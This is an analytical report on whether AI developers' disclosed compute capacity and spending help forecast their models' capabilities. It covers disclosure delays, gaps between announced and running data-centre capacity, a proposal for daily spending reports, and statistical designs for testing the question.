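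We can follow two sites from the start of construction to the release of a model trained there. xAI switched on the first part of Colossus in September 2024 and released Grok 3, which it trained there, in February 2025, so $L$ was about five months. Including the 122 days of construction, the total was about nine months. OpenAI's partners began building at Abilene, Texas, in the second quarter of 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which it trained at the site, by late April 2026, about two years later.

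A developer can also skip most of these steps by moving chips from other work to a training run. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated that this could let developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their fleets grew more slowly.

### When the figures become public

OpenAI published its capacity for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in a single post on 18 January 2026. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reported the figures as new. The table compares this publication delay with the delays for other figures, assuming that OpenAI's figures are for the end of each year.

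| Figure | End of the period | Public by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity, 2023 | 31 December 2023 | 18 January 2026 | 24.6 months |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 18 January 2026 | 12.6 months |
| OpenAI's capacity, 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 18 January 2026 | 18 days |
| Epoch AI's first estimates for five developers | 31 December 2025 | 20 May 2026 | 4.6 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 3.9 months |
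| Anthropic's compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 3 November 2026 | 1.1 months |

The 2023 and 2024 figures came too late to serve as a warning. By the time OpenAI published its capacity for the end of 2024, it had released GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and the best ECI score had risen from 142.7 to 155.1. The 2025 figure was much more timely, appearing about three months before GPT-5.5. But this was a single voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI has no duty to repeat it.

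Spending reports reached the public sooner but implied slower growth. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated from mid-year spending figures that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Power figures published four months later implied that it had roughly quadrupled in each of the past two years. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had to rely on the spending-based estimate, which was probably too low.

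Some of the delay comes from legal procedure. Anthropic (2026) sent a draft of its S-1 to the US securities regulator on 1 June, but the filing did not become public until late October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* calls the filing the clearest view yet of how such companies pay for their models. Listed companies have to report every quarter, so later delays should be closer to the one month Anthropic took to publish its third-quarter results.

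Chip suppliers' figures can appear before the chips are running. By 4 November 2026, Epoch AI had estimated in *Our latest work* that Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's TPUs came to 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's. Epoch's rule of thumb is that chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold, so many of these were probably still idle. Shipment totals therefore give useful early warning for the industry as a whole, but they don't show which developer will use the chips.

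Satellite images can give earlier notice of a particular site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used permits and construction progress to forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion would start operating in January 2028. The estimates are rough. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if it can't yet see cooling or power equipment. It also warns that its cooling model could overstate or understate a building's capacity by a factor of two, although its estimates have been closer than that wherever it could check them.

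Outsiders also miss many sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public sources to list large AI computing systems, and it covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. Its coverage is better for the systems that matter most for forecasting, as it lists about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

### Announced plans and what developers built

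Plans give far more notice than records of past capacity, but it is hard to know how much of a plan to believe. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up to 19 months before the capacity would be running.

OpenAI's Stargate project shows how far announced capacity can exceed running capacity. In January 2025, OpenAI pledged to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed that goal, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. Twelve days earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had found only 0.6 GW running across the project's seven US sites, all of it at Abilene. "Securing" capacity evidently means signing for it, and reading the 10 GW as running hardware would have overstated the amount by a factor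 of about 17.

Abilene itself was roughly on schedule. The builder, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after it started. Half of that was running in April, and Epoch expected the rest by the third quarter. But OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. A satellite image of the extra buildings would not show which company was going to use them.

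Two other Stargate sites are running later than announced. OpenAI had said its sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch now expects the Milam County site to be complete at the end of 2028 and has no completion date for Lordstown. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that OpenAI is building more slowly than its competitors, even though speed was central to the project from its launch.

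Delays are common across the industry:

- SynMax's satellite data suggested that major projects involving OpenAI, Microsoft and others would miss their 2026 dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies deny this.
- TechSpot reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the AI data centres planned in the US for 2026 would be late or never open. At least 16 GW was supposed to start up that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction.
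- For 2027, one industry forecast expected about 37 GW to start operating. As Business Report notes, builders had not even begun clearing land for about 20 GW of that by August 2026.

A delay of three months matters more than it might seem. If OpenAI's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year towards 12 GW at the end of 2027, a three-month slip would leave it with

$$\frac{12}{2.5^{0.25}} \approx 9.5 \text{ GW},$$

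which is about 20% less. OpenAI's surplus over its trend in 2025 was also about 20%. An ordinary construction delay can therefore hide a surge of that size, or make normal growth look like a slowdown.

Forecasts for Anthropic also seem to have come down. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. In November, The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reported that people with knowledge of its plans expected more than 3.5 GW. If the final figure is close to 3.5 GW, the May forecasts were at least 40% too high. Anthropic aims to double its capacity in 2027.

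Contracts with payment dates are probably the best compromise between early notice and reliability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's S-1 listed $70.7 billion of obligations, mostly for computing, that fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the previous twelve months, and Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $88 billion. The obligations cover about 80% of that amount, which supports a continuation of the trend.

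### Would hardware figures have signalled the recent jumps?

The reasoning models of late 2024 produced a clear jump of nearly 13 points on the ECI in six months. The hardware figures available at the time pointed to Meta, which had announced its plan for 600,000 H100e, and xAI, which had just switched on Colossus. OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models, had published no capacity figure.

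OpenAI's figures would not have helped even if it had published them on time. In the earlier equation for training compute and release date, a gain of 12.7 points in half a year requires

$$\ln \frac{C_1}{C_0} = \frac{12.7 - 7.1 \times 0.5}{4.0} \approx 2.3,$$

or about ten times the training compute. OpenAI's whole fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2024, which is less than twofold in six months. A forecaster who knew this would have expected much slower progress, because the gain came mainly from a new training method.

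Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, is a harder case because it is unclear whether it was a jump in general capability. IFP calls it a significant jump in cybersecurity. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models follow a new, steeper trend, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. In June, the best ECI score of any released model was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Extending Epoch's trend of 14 points a year from April 2025 gives about 161, so Fable 5 was about a point above the trend, well within the uncertainty of its score. This doesn't rule out a large gain in cybersecurity, because a gain in one field can have little effect on the ECI.

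Outsiders had some evidence of Anthropic's growing compute before Mythos. They could follow the construction of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which had around 500,000 H100e for Anthropic by the end of 2025. But the company was known to be short of compute. The Indian Express describes it as running out late that year, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in December of a "cone of uncertainty" about how much it would need. Most of the large deals that followed came too late to have affected Mythos Preview.

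According to Anthropic's later filing, the company spent $2.3 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, about $5.0 billion in the second half and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending therefore grew 2.1-fold and then 1.8-fold, close to the doubling every half-year that a fourfold annual trend implies. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview in late 2025 or early 2026, its spending was growing at an ordinary rate then. Even a forecaster who had known these totals at the time would have had no reason to expect a jump in cybersecurity capability.

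### Publishing compute spending every day

One proposal for shortening the delay would have every leading developer publish audited daily figures for its compute spending, divided into training and inference (running finished models). The reasoning is that a developer close to a decisive breakthrough would secretly buy as much compute as it could. With the published figures, rivals and the public could raise the alarm when spending suddenly rose. Auditors would trace chips rented through intermediaries, and executives would face fines or prosecution for false reports.

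Daily figures would have revealed Anthropic's surge in compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 as it happened, one to four months before it was reported. The company's revenue per dollar of compute implies that it spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. It then spent nearly $10 billion in the third, over 40% more than if spending had grown from its first-quarter level at a rate of fourfold a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported this after the company amended its filing in November.

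It isn't clear that this surge should have alarmed anyone. Anthropic buys short-term compute when customers want more than its long-term contracts can supply, and it pays more per unit, so its capacity grew less than its spending. In mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of the ECI, but the company had also been in first place in June, before the surge.

Accounting would cause other false alarms. Anthropic records the cost of long-term compute when the supplier makes it available, whether or not demand has changed. Its contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is roughly $100 million a day, almost as much as Anthropic's total daily compute spending in the third quarter. As that capacity arrives, recorded spending will rise sharply even if nothing has changed in the company's research. At Google and Meta, spending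 figures could instead miss real changes, because these companies own most of their chips and have already paid for them. They could move thousands of chips to a training run with little change in daily spending. Chip-hours would be a better measure for them than dollars.

Daily readings also create many chances for false alarms. If the alarm went off by mistake on one day in a thousand for each developer, monitoring five developers would produce about two false alarms a year ($5 \times 365 / 1000 \approx 1.8$). The ECI shows only one clear jump since 2023, so most alarms would probably be false even if the system caught every real jump.

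The warning would also come fairly late, because spending rises when chips become available, and developers sign contracts a year or more before that. If a model were released as soon after its hardware started running as Grok 3 was, daily figures would give about five months' notice. Publishing new contracts and their delivery dates would give more. The six-month plans that the abandoned US rule would have required would also have given more notice, but only to the government.

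Daily totals would miss progress that comes from better methods on the same chips. The split between training and inference would show some of it, for example if a developer moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to a new training run. But training and inference are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, and AI agents that do research for their developer are finished models in use. An auditor could reasonably count either as inference, so a surge in automated research might look like a rise in customer use unless developers reported internal use separately.

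How serious this gap is depends on whether AI systems can speed up AI research without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI systems improve algorithms, and the better algorithms produce AI systems that improve them faster still. The main objection is that testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute, so progress would stall unless the developer bought more chips. In that case, a spending alarm would work fairly well. Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, does not find the objection convincing and sees a good chance that a compute shortage would not slow the process. If Forethought is right, an alarm based on total spending could miss the acceleration it was meant to detect. In August, IFP found only limited evidence on whether the partial automation of AI research was already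 speeding up progress.

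## How to test whether disclosure adds information

No published study appears to have tested whether figures on developers' hardware holdings or compute in use improve forecasts of their later models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, claims that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute does. But it means compute adjusted for better software, and a forecaster can't make that adjustment for models that don't exist yet. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, but it used the training compute of individual models and did not combine compute with release dates.

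*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) compares the total stock of computing capacity with an index of AI progress, assuming that AI research uses a constant fraction of that stock. Because the paper uses a single time series instead of one for each developer, it can't easily separate the effect of compute from the effects of anything else that grew steadily.

Two studies of academic papers have much larger samples. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) collected data on the chips reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences, and 5,360 of those papers gave both the type and the number. *Chasing Compute* examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and surveyed 229 authors about their resources. Both studies measure how other researchers received a paper,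 which is very different from measuring what a developer's next model can do.

A shortage of data explains much of the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, and Epoch AI did not publish its first estimates of five developers' compute in use until 2026. Researchers could still start testing now, using a regression, forecasts registered in advance or a randomised experiment.

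### A regression on several developers

A panel regression uses data on several developers over several years. Here the outcome is the change in a developer's best ECI score over the next year:

$$S_{j,t+1} - S_{j,t} = a + p\,S_{j,t} + q\,t + \beta\,u_{j,t} + \varepsilon_{j,t}.$$

$S_{j,t}$ is developer $j$'s best score at the end of year $t$, $u$ is its off-trend compute, and $\varepsilon$ is everything the equation leaves out. The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of extra ECI points associated with ten times the expected compute. If $\beta$ is zero, compute adds no information beyond the score and the date. The equation includes the current score because developers that are far behind tend to catch up, as Meta did in 2026.

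To calculate off-trend compute, the researcher needs a rule for what growth to expect. The simplest rule assumes that each developer repeats last year's growth. If $K$ is compute in use,

$$u_{j,t} = \log_{10}\frac{K_{j,t}}{K_{j,t-1}} - \log_{10}\frac{K_{j,t-1}}{K_{j,t-2}}.$$

Calculating $u$ requires compute estimates for three successive year-ends. Epoch AI has these only for OpenAI, so the panel so far contains one observation. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, so $u$ is about 0.08. OpenAI's best score then rose by 6.6 points in the first half of 2026, slightly less than the 7 points that Epoch's trend implies.

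The rule for expected growth can matter as much as the data. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and $7.3 billion in 2025. Its spending grew about 2.7-fold in 2025, so it must have grown roughly sixfold in 2024. Under the rule above, its 2025 spending was 57% below trend. If the researcher had expected fourfold growth every year, spending would have been about a third below trend. Despite this shortfall, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model by June 2026.

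The researcher also has to choose a lag between compute and capability. In its study of final training runs, Epoch AI matched compute spending to models released one quarter later, but Grok 3 came out five months after the first part of Colossus started running. Measuring the capability gain over one year covers both cases.

Such choices multiply quickly. Three measures of compute, three lags and two measures of capability make 18 possible regressions. If compute had no effect and the regressions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance is

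$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60\%.$$

The researcher should therefore publish the choices before looking at any results.

The ECI is a good outcome for this purpose because compute plays no part in calculating it. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark results alone, with no assumption about compute, release date or developer. A correlation between compute and the ECI therefore can't come from the index itself, though it could still come from compute estimates that analysts derived from benchmark scores.

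Mertens and colleagues had data on 809 models, enough to give each major developer its own term in their equation. Five developers followed for three or four years provide too few observations for that. In such a short panel, separate developer terms would also bias the coefficient on the current score.

### Forecasts registered in advance

Even a carefully planned regression on past data can benefit from hindsight, because the researcher already knows roughly what happened. Registering forecasts in advance avoids this. On 1 January, a researcher publishes three sets of forecasts of each developer's best score as of 31 December, along with the formulas and data behind them. The first set uses only dates and past scores. The second adds that day's outside estimates of compute, and the third replaces those estimates with the developers' own disclosures.

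All of these forecasts are worth making, because compute figures could be useful even if disclosure adds almost nothing. If outside estimates are already good enough, forecasts based on disclosures will be no more accurate than those based on estimates.

For single-number forecasts, the researcher can compare squared errors. But a compute figure might leave the central forecast unchanged and justify a narrower range around it, and squared error would miss that. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the quality of the whole range:

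$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be $x$ or less, and $y$ is the actual result. $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 0 when $x$ is below $y$ and 1 otherwise, which is what $F(x)$ would be for a perfect forecast. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS is the size of the error.

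Forecasters can expect a narrower forecast to score better only when they have grounds for the extra confidence. Suppose two forecasters both expect a result of 170, with bell-shaped uncertainty, but one uses a standard deviation of 5 points and the other uses 2. If the result is 170, the wider forecast scores 1.2 and the narrower one 0.5, where lower is better. If the result is 180, they score 7.3 and 8.9.

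Comparing the formulas' errors directly is biased against the formula that includes compute. The formula without compute is a special case of it, with $\beta = 0$, and statisticians call such models nested. If $\beta$ really is zero, an estimate from limited data will still miss zero by chance, which makes the larger model's forecasts slightly worse on average. Equal errors would therefore be mild evidence that compute helps.

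The economists Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let $\hat y_1$ be the forecast without compute and $\hat y_2$ the forecast with it. For each result $y$, the researcher calculates

$$f = (y - \hat y_1)^2 - \big[(y - \hat y_2)^2 - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2\big].$$

The last term compensates the larger model for the noise in its estimate. Multiplying out gives a simpler form,

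$$f = 2\,(y - \hat y_1)(\hat y_2 - \hat y_1),$$

which is positive whenever the compute figures moved the forecast in the right direction. If the average of $f$ is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the compute figures pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

For example, suppose the forecast is 170 without the compute figures and 173 with them, and the result is 171. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so adding the compute figures made the forecast worse. But $f = 2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$, because the figures moved the forecast in the right direction, though too far.

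The Clark–West test can favour disclosed figures that would have made real forecasts worse. It tests whether compute contains any information, while the plain difference in forecast errors shows whether a forecaster could have used that information with the data available. A researcher should report both. When people make the forecasts instead of formulas, neither forecast is a special case of the other, so the researcher should test the plain difference.

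### A randomised experiment

A randomised experiment can measure whether forecasters ignore useful figures or overreact to them. The organiser gives a large group of forecasters the same briefing on release dates, benchmark scores and market prices, then randomly assigns each person to receive outside estimates of compute, the developers' own figures, or neither. Everyone forecasts the same future scores. Once the results are in, the organiser compares the groups' average CRPS. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and background knowledge, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the figures.

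People who aren't given the compute figures should get something equally long to read, such as details of the developers' offices. Otherwise the experiment might measure only the effect of spending more time on the question.

Keeping the figures from the comparison group is hard, because good forecasters look things up and Epoch AI's estimates are public. The experiment would therefore work best with unpublished figures. A company about to disclose its capacity could give some forecasters the numbers a month early under a confidentiality agreement, though the numbers might count as inside information if the company is listed. Past cases with the names removed are a poor substitute, because anyone who follows AI would recognise a developer whose compute grew 17-fold in two years.

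Recruiting more people solves only part of the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters' average scores differ with a standard deviation of 2 points and that seeing compute figures improves them by half a point. Detecting this with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, takes about

$$2 \times 7.85 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 251$$

people in each group. (The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% power.) But all of them are forecasting the same five developers. If the developer with the biggest surge in compute happens to do well that year, everyone who saw the figures will look skilled. The organiser would have good evidence that the figures helped in that year, and would need more years to find out whether they help in general.

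### How many observations a test needs

The illustrative calculation below shows roughly how long the panel regression would take to detect an effect, and how much sooner it could detect one with exact figures instead of outside estimates.

Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year while compute grows fourfold. If compute deserves credit for all of this progress, ten times more compute is worth

$$\frac{15}{\log_{10} 4} \approx 25 \text{ points}.$$

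The true value is probably lower, because better algorithms deserve some of the credit.

Suppose also that off-trend compute has a standard deviation of 0.15 in $\log_{10}$, so a developer one standard deviation above its trend has about 40% more compute than expected. OpenAI's 20% surplus in 2025 was about half that.

We assume that the noise in yearly gains has a standard deviation of 5 points. This is close to the standard deviation of 5.5 for 2025, when Google DeepMind gained 17.9 points on Epoch AI's scores, xAI 16.2, Anthropic 15.7, OpenAI 12.4 and Meta 4.1. Meta's small gain accounts for most of that spread.

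The variance that off-trend compute explains is $(25 \times 0.15)^2 \approx 14.1$, and the noise variance is $5^2 = 25$. For 80% power, the number of independent observations is about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{25}{14.1} \approx 14.$$

Outside estimates contain errors. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.008 to 2.549 million H100e, which implies an error with a standard deviation of

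$$\frac{\log_{10}(2.549/1.008)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 0.12.$$

The share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences in compute is then

$$\lambda = \frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.61.$$

The errors weaken the measured relationship, and the part of the true effect that the estimates miss becomes extra noise:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{25 + (1-\lambda) \times 14.1}{\lambda \times 14.1} \approx 28.$$

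Exact figures would therefore halve the number of observations needed. The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square error of a forecaster who already knows $\beta$.

| Value of ten times more compute (ECI points) | Observations needed, exact figures | Observations needed, outside estimates | Typical error without compute | Typical error with estimates | Typical error with exact figures |
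|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (all progress comes from compute) | 14 | 28 | 6.25 | 5.52 | 5.00 |
| 20 (steepest slope in the earlier sections) | 22 | 41 | 5.83 | 5.34 | 5.00 |
| 12.5 (half of progress comes from compute) | 56 | 97 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| 9.2 (the Llama slope) | 103 | 174 | 5.19 | 5.07 | 5.00 |

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes the researcher already knows how large the noise is. Correcting for this adds about three observations to the first row.

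Epoch's five developers would provide five observations a year from the end of 2026, in addition to OpenAI's one for 2025. In the most favourable case, the test would need exact figures up to the end of 2028, and researchers would know the results a year later. With outside estimates, they would need figures up to the end of 2031. Mandatory reporting would give them an answer about three years sooner, as long as it covered earlier years too. Assuming the Llama slope, the test would take about twenty years with exact figures and thirty-five with estimates.

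The estimate of 28 observations may also be too low. The error of 0.12 applies to compute in a single year, but off-trend compute combines three years and counts the middle one twice. If Epoch's errors were independent from year to year, the combined error would be $0.12 \times \sqrt{1 + 4 + 1} \approx 0.29$, and the test would need about 98 observations. If Epoch overstated DeepMind's share of Google's chips by the same factor every year, the errors would cancel. The actual error is probably between these two cases. But DeepMind's interval is wider than most, and using the average error of all five developers lowers the estimate from 28 to about 23.

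A test based on training compute would start from worse data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says estimates of training compute are likely to be off by up to a factor of two, and could be off by a factor of five for recent models whose developers kept the figure secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. By comparison, Epoch's interval for DeepMind's compute in use extends to a factor of about 1.6 either side of the central estimate.

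Reporting R&D compute separately could help about as much as reporting exact totals. OpenAI's R&D share of compute fell to about 0.7 times its earlier level in a year, and Anthropic's rose to about 1.3 times. These changes are nearly as large as the assumed surprises in total compute. If only R&D compute affects progress and the R&D share typically changes by 0.13 in $\log_{10}$, the most favourable case needs 38 observations with estimated totals, 20 with exact totals and 8 with exact R&D compute.

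Detecting an effect is also easier than using it to improve forecasts. With the Llama slope, knowing off-trend compute exactly would lower a forecaster's expected squared error by 1.9, but estimating that slope from 14 observations would raise the error by about $25/14 \approx 1.8$. Exact figures would therefore barely improve the forecasts, and outside estimates would make them slightly worse, even though compute does affect progress.

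### Estimates that change after the fact

Suppose analysts see Anthropic's models doing well and conclude that the company must have had more compute in 2025 than they had thought. They raise the old estimate, and a researcher who downloads the new data finds that compute predicted Anthropic's success. The revision may be correct, but forecasters didn't have that figure when it would have been useful. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the estimates whenever they register a forecast.

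Scores also change. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for the whole index. A forecaster should use the edition available on the day of the forecast. To measure the gain, the researcher should take the starting and final scores from the same later edition, so that a change of method isn't counted as progress.

The index may also become noisier as models approach full marks on its benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of one hard mathematics test. A 50% score implies an ECI of about 162 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a 95% score implies an ECI of 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points. Other benchmarks would reduce that uncertainty, but if the full 4 points added to the noise in yearly gains, the most favourable case would need 23 observations instead of 14.

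### Few developers, and not independent ones

Developers copy each other, so some of the benefit of one developer's compute goes to its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

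A regression that compares developers with each other leaves out the part of compute's benefit that they share. Its estimate of compute's effect could be close to zero even if the industry's total compute drives progress for everyone. That estimate would be right for forecasting which developer will lead but misleading for forecasting how fast the best models will improve.

A new training method or a chip shortage can affect every developer in the same year, which also reduces the number of independent observations. If the researcher accounts for this with a separate term for each year, five developers provide only four independent comparisons a year, and both dates above come about a year later.

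Adding Chinese developers would help more than refining the statistics. The ECI already covers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, so only the compute estimates are missing. Epoch says this gap exists because it knows the American industry better, and it doesn't rule out covering Chinese developers later.

### Who chooses to disclose

OpenAI published its power figures to support a commercial argument about growth, and a company with disappointing growth would have had less reason to publish. If developers disclosed their compute only when it was above trend, the disclosed figures would vary less than the full set of figures. The most favourable case would then need about 38 observations instead of 14.

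Selective disclosure can also distort the result. Suppose a company publishes when either its fleet or its next model is likely to impress investors. Among the companies that publish, those with ordinary fleets will tend to have strong models on the way. Compute will look like a weaker predictor than it is, because companies with ordinary fleets and ordinary models are missing from the data.

Mandatory reporting would remove this problem. Using outside estimates for every developer, including those that disclose nothing, would also remove it, but with larger errors. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* instead recommends making training and inference hardware a standard part of the documentation for each released model. Researchers would then have a regular record for every released model, though not a count of all the hardware a developer holds.

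### Good models pay for more compute

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, mainly because customers wanted its models for coding and similar work. Its compute spending surged later, in the third quarter. If Anthropic's models improve unusually fast in 2027, a regression will attribute the improvement to the surge in compute, even though the company's revenue had already shown that it was doing well.

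The forecast without compute should therefore include revenue wherever it is public. Researchers could take it from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a database of developers' revenue, funding, staff and compute. If $\beta$ falls to zero once revenue is included, forecasters who have revenue figures don't need the compute figures. Each added control worsens the shortage of observations, so a researcher could include revenue and perhaps one other measure, but no more.

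The regression can also understate the effect of extra research compute. When demand surges, a developer may buy chips mainly to serve customers, so its total compute rises while its researchers get no more.

None of these controls would establish that compute causes progress. To show that, researchers need changes in compute that are unrelated to demand or talent. For example, a late grid connection can leave a developer short of chips for reasons unrelated to its models. Data-centre delays are common enough for such a comparison, but few affect a large share of one developer's chips.

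### Companies that know they are being watched

If regulators or investors start to act on reported compute, companies will have reason to influence the number they report. A developer could lower it by renting through a partner or starting a contract just after the reporting date, or raise it to impress investors by counting chips it has not yet installed.

The choice of unit also affects how fast a developer's computing capacity appears to grow. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity, the basis of the H100e, grew only 2.6-fold. Chips with faster memory and better connections can serve agents well without a higher peak speed. A developer under scrutiny could buy more of those chips and report slower growth than its researchers and customers would see in practice. If rules required developers to disclose the number of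 each type of chip, instead of one total, outsiders could calculate both measures.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that compute figures are already becoming a less reliable proxy for capability and may need periodic reassessment. Any estimate of $\beta$ may also need reassessment, because a value estimated from voluntary figures may not hold once reporting is compulsory. Researchers would therefore have to keep registering forecasts with and without compute after the law took effect.
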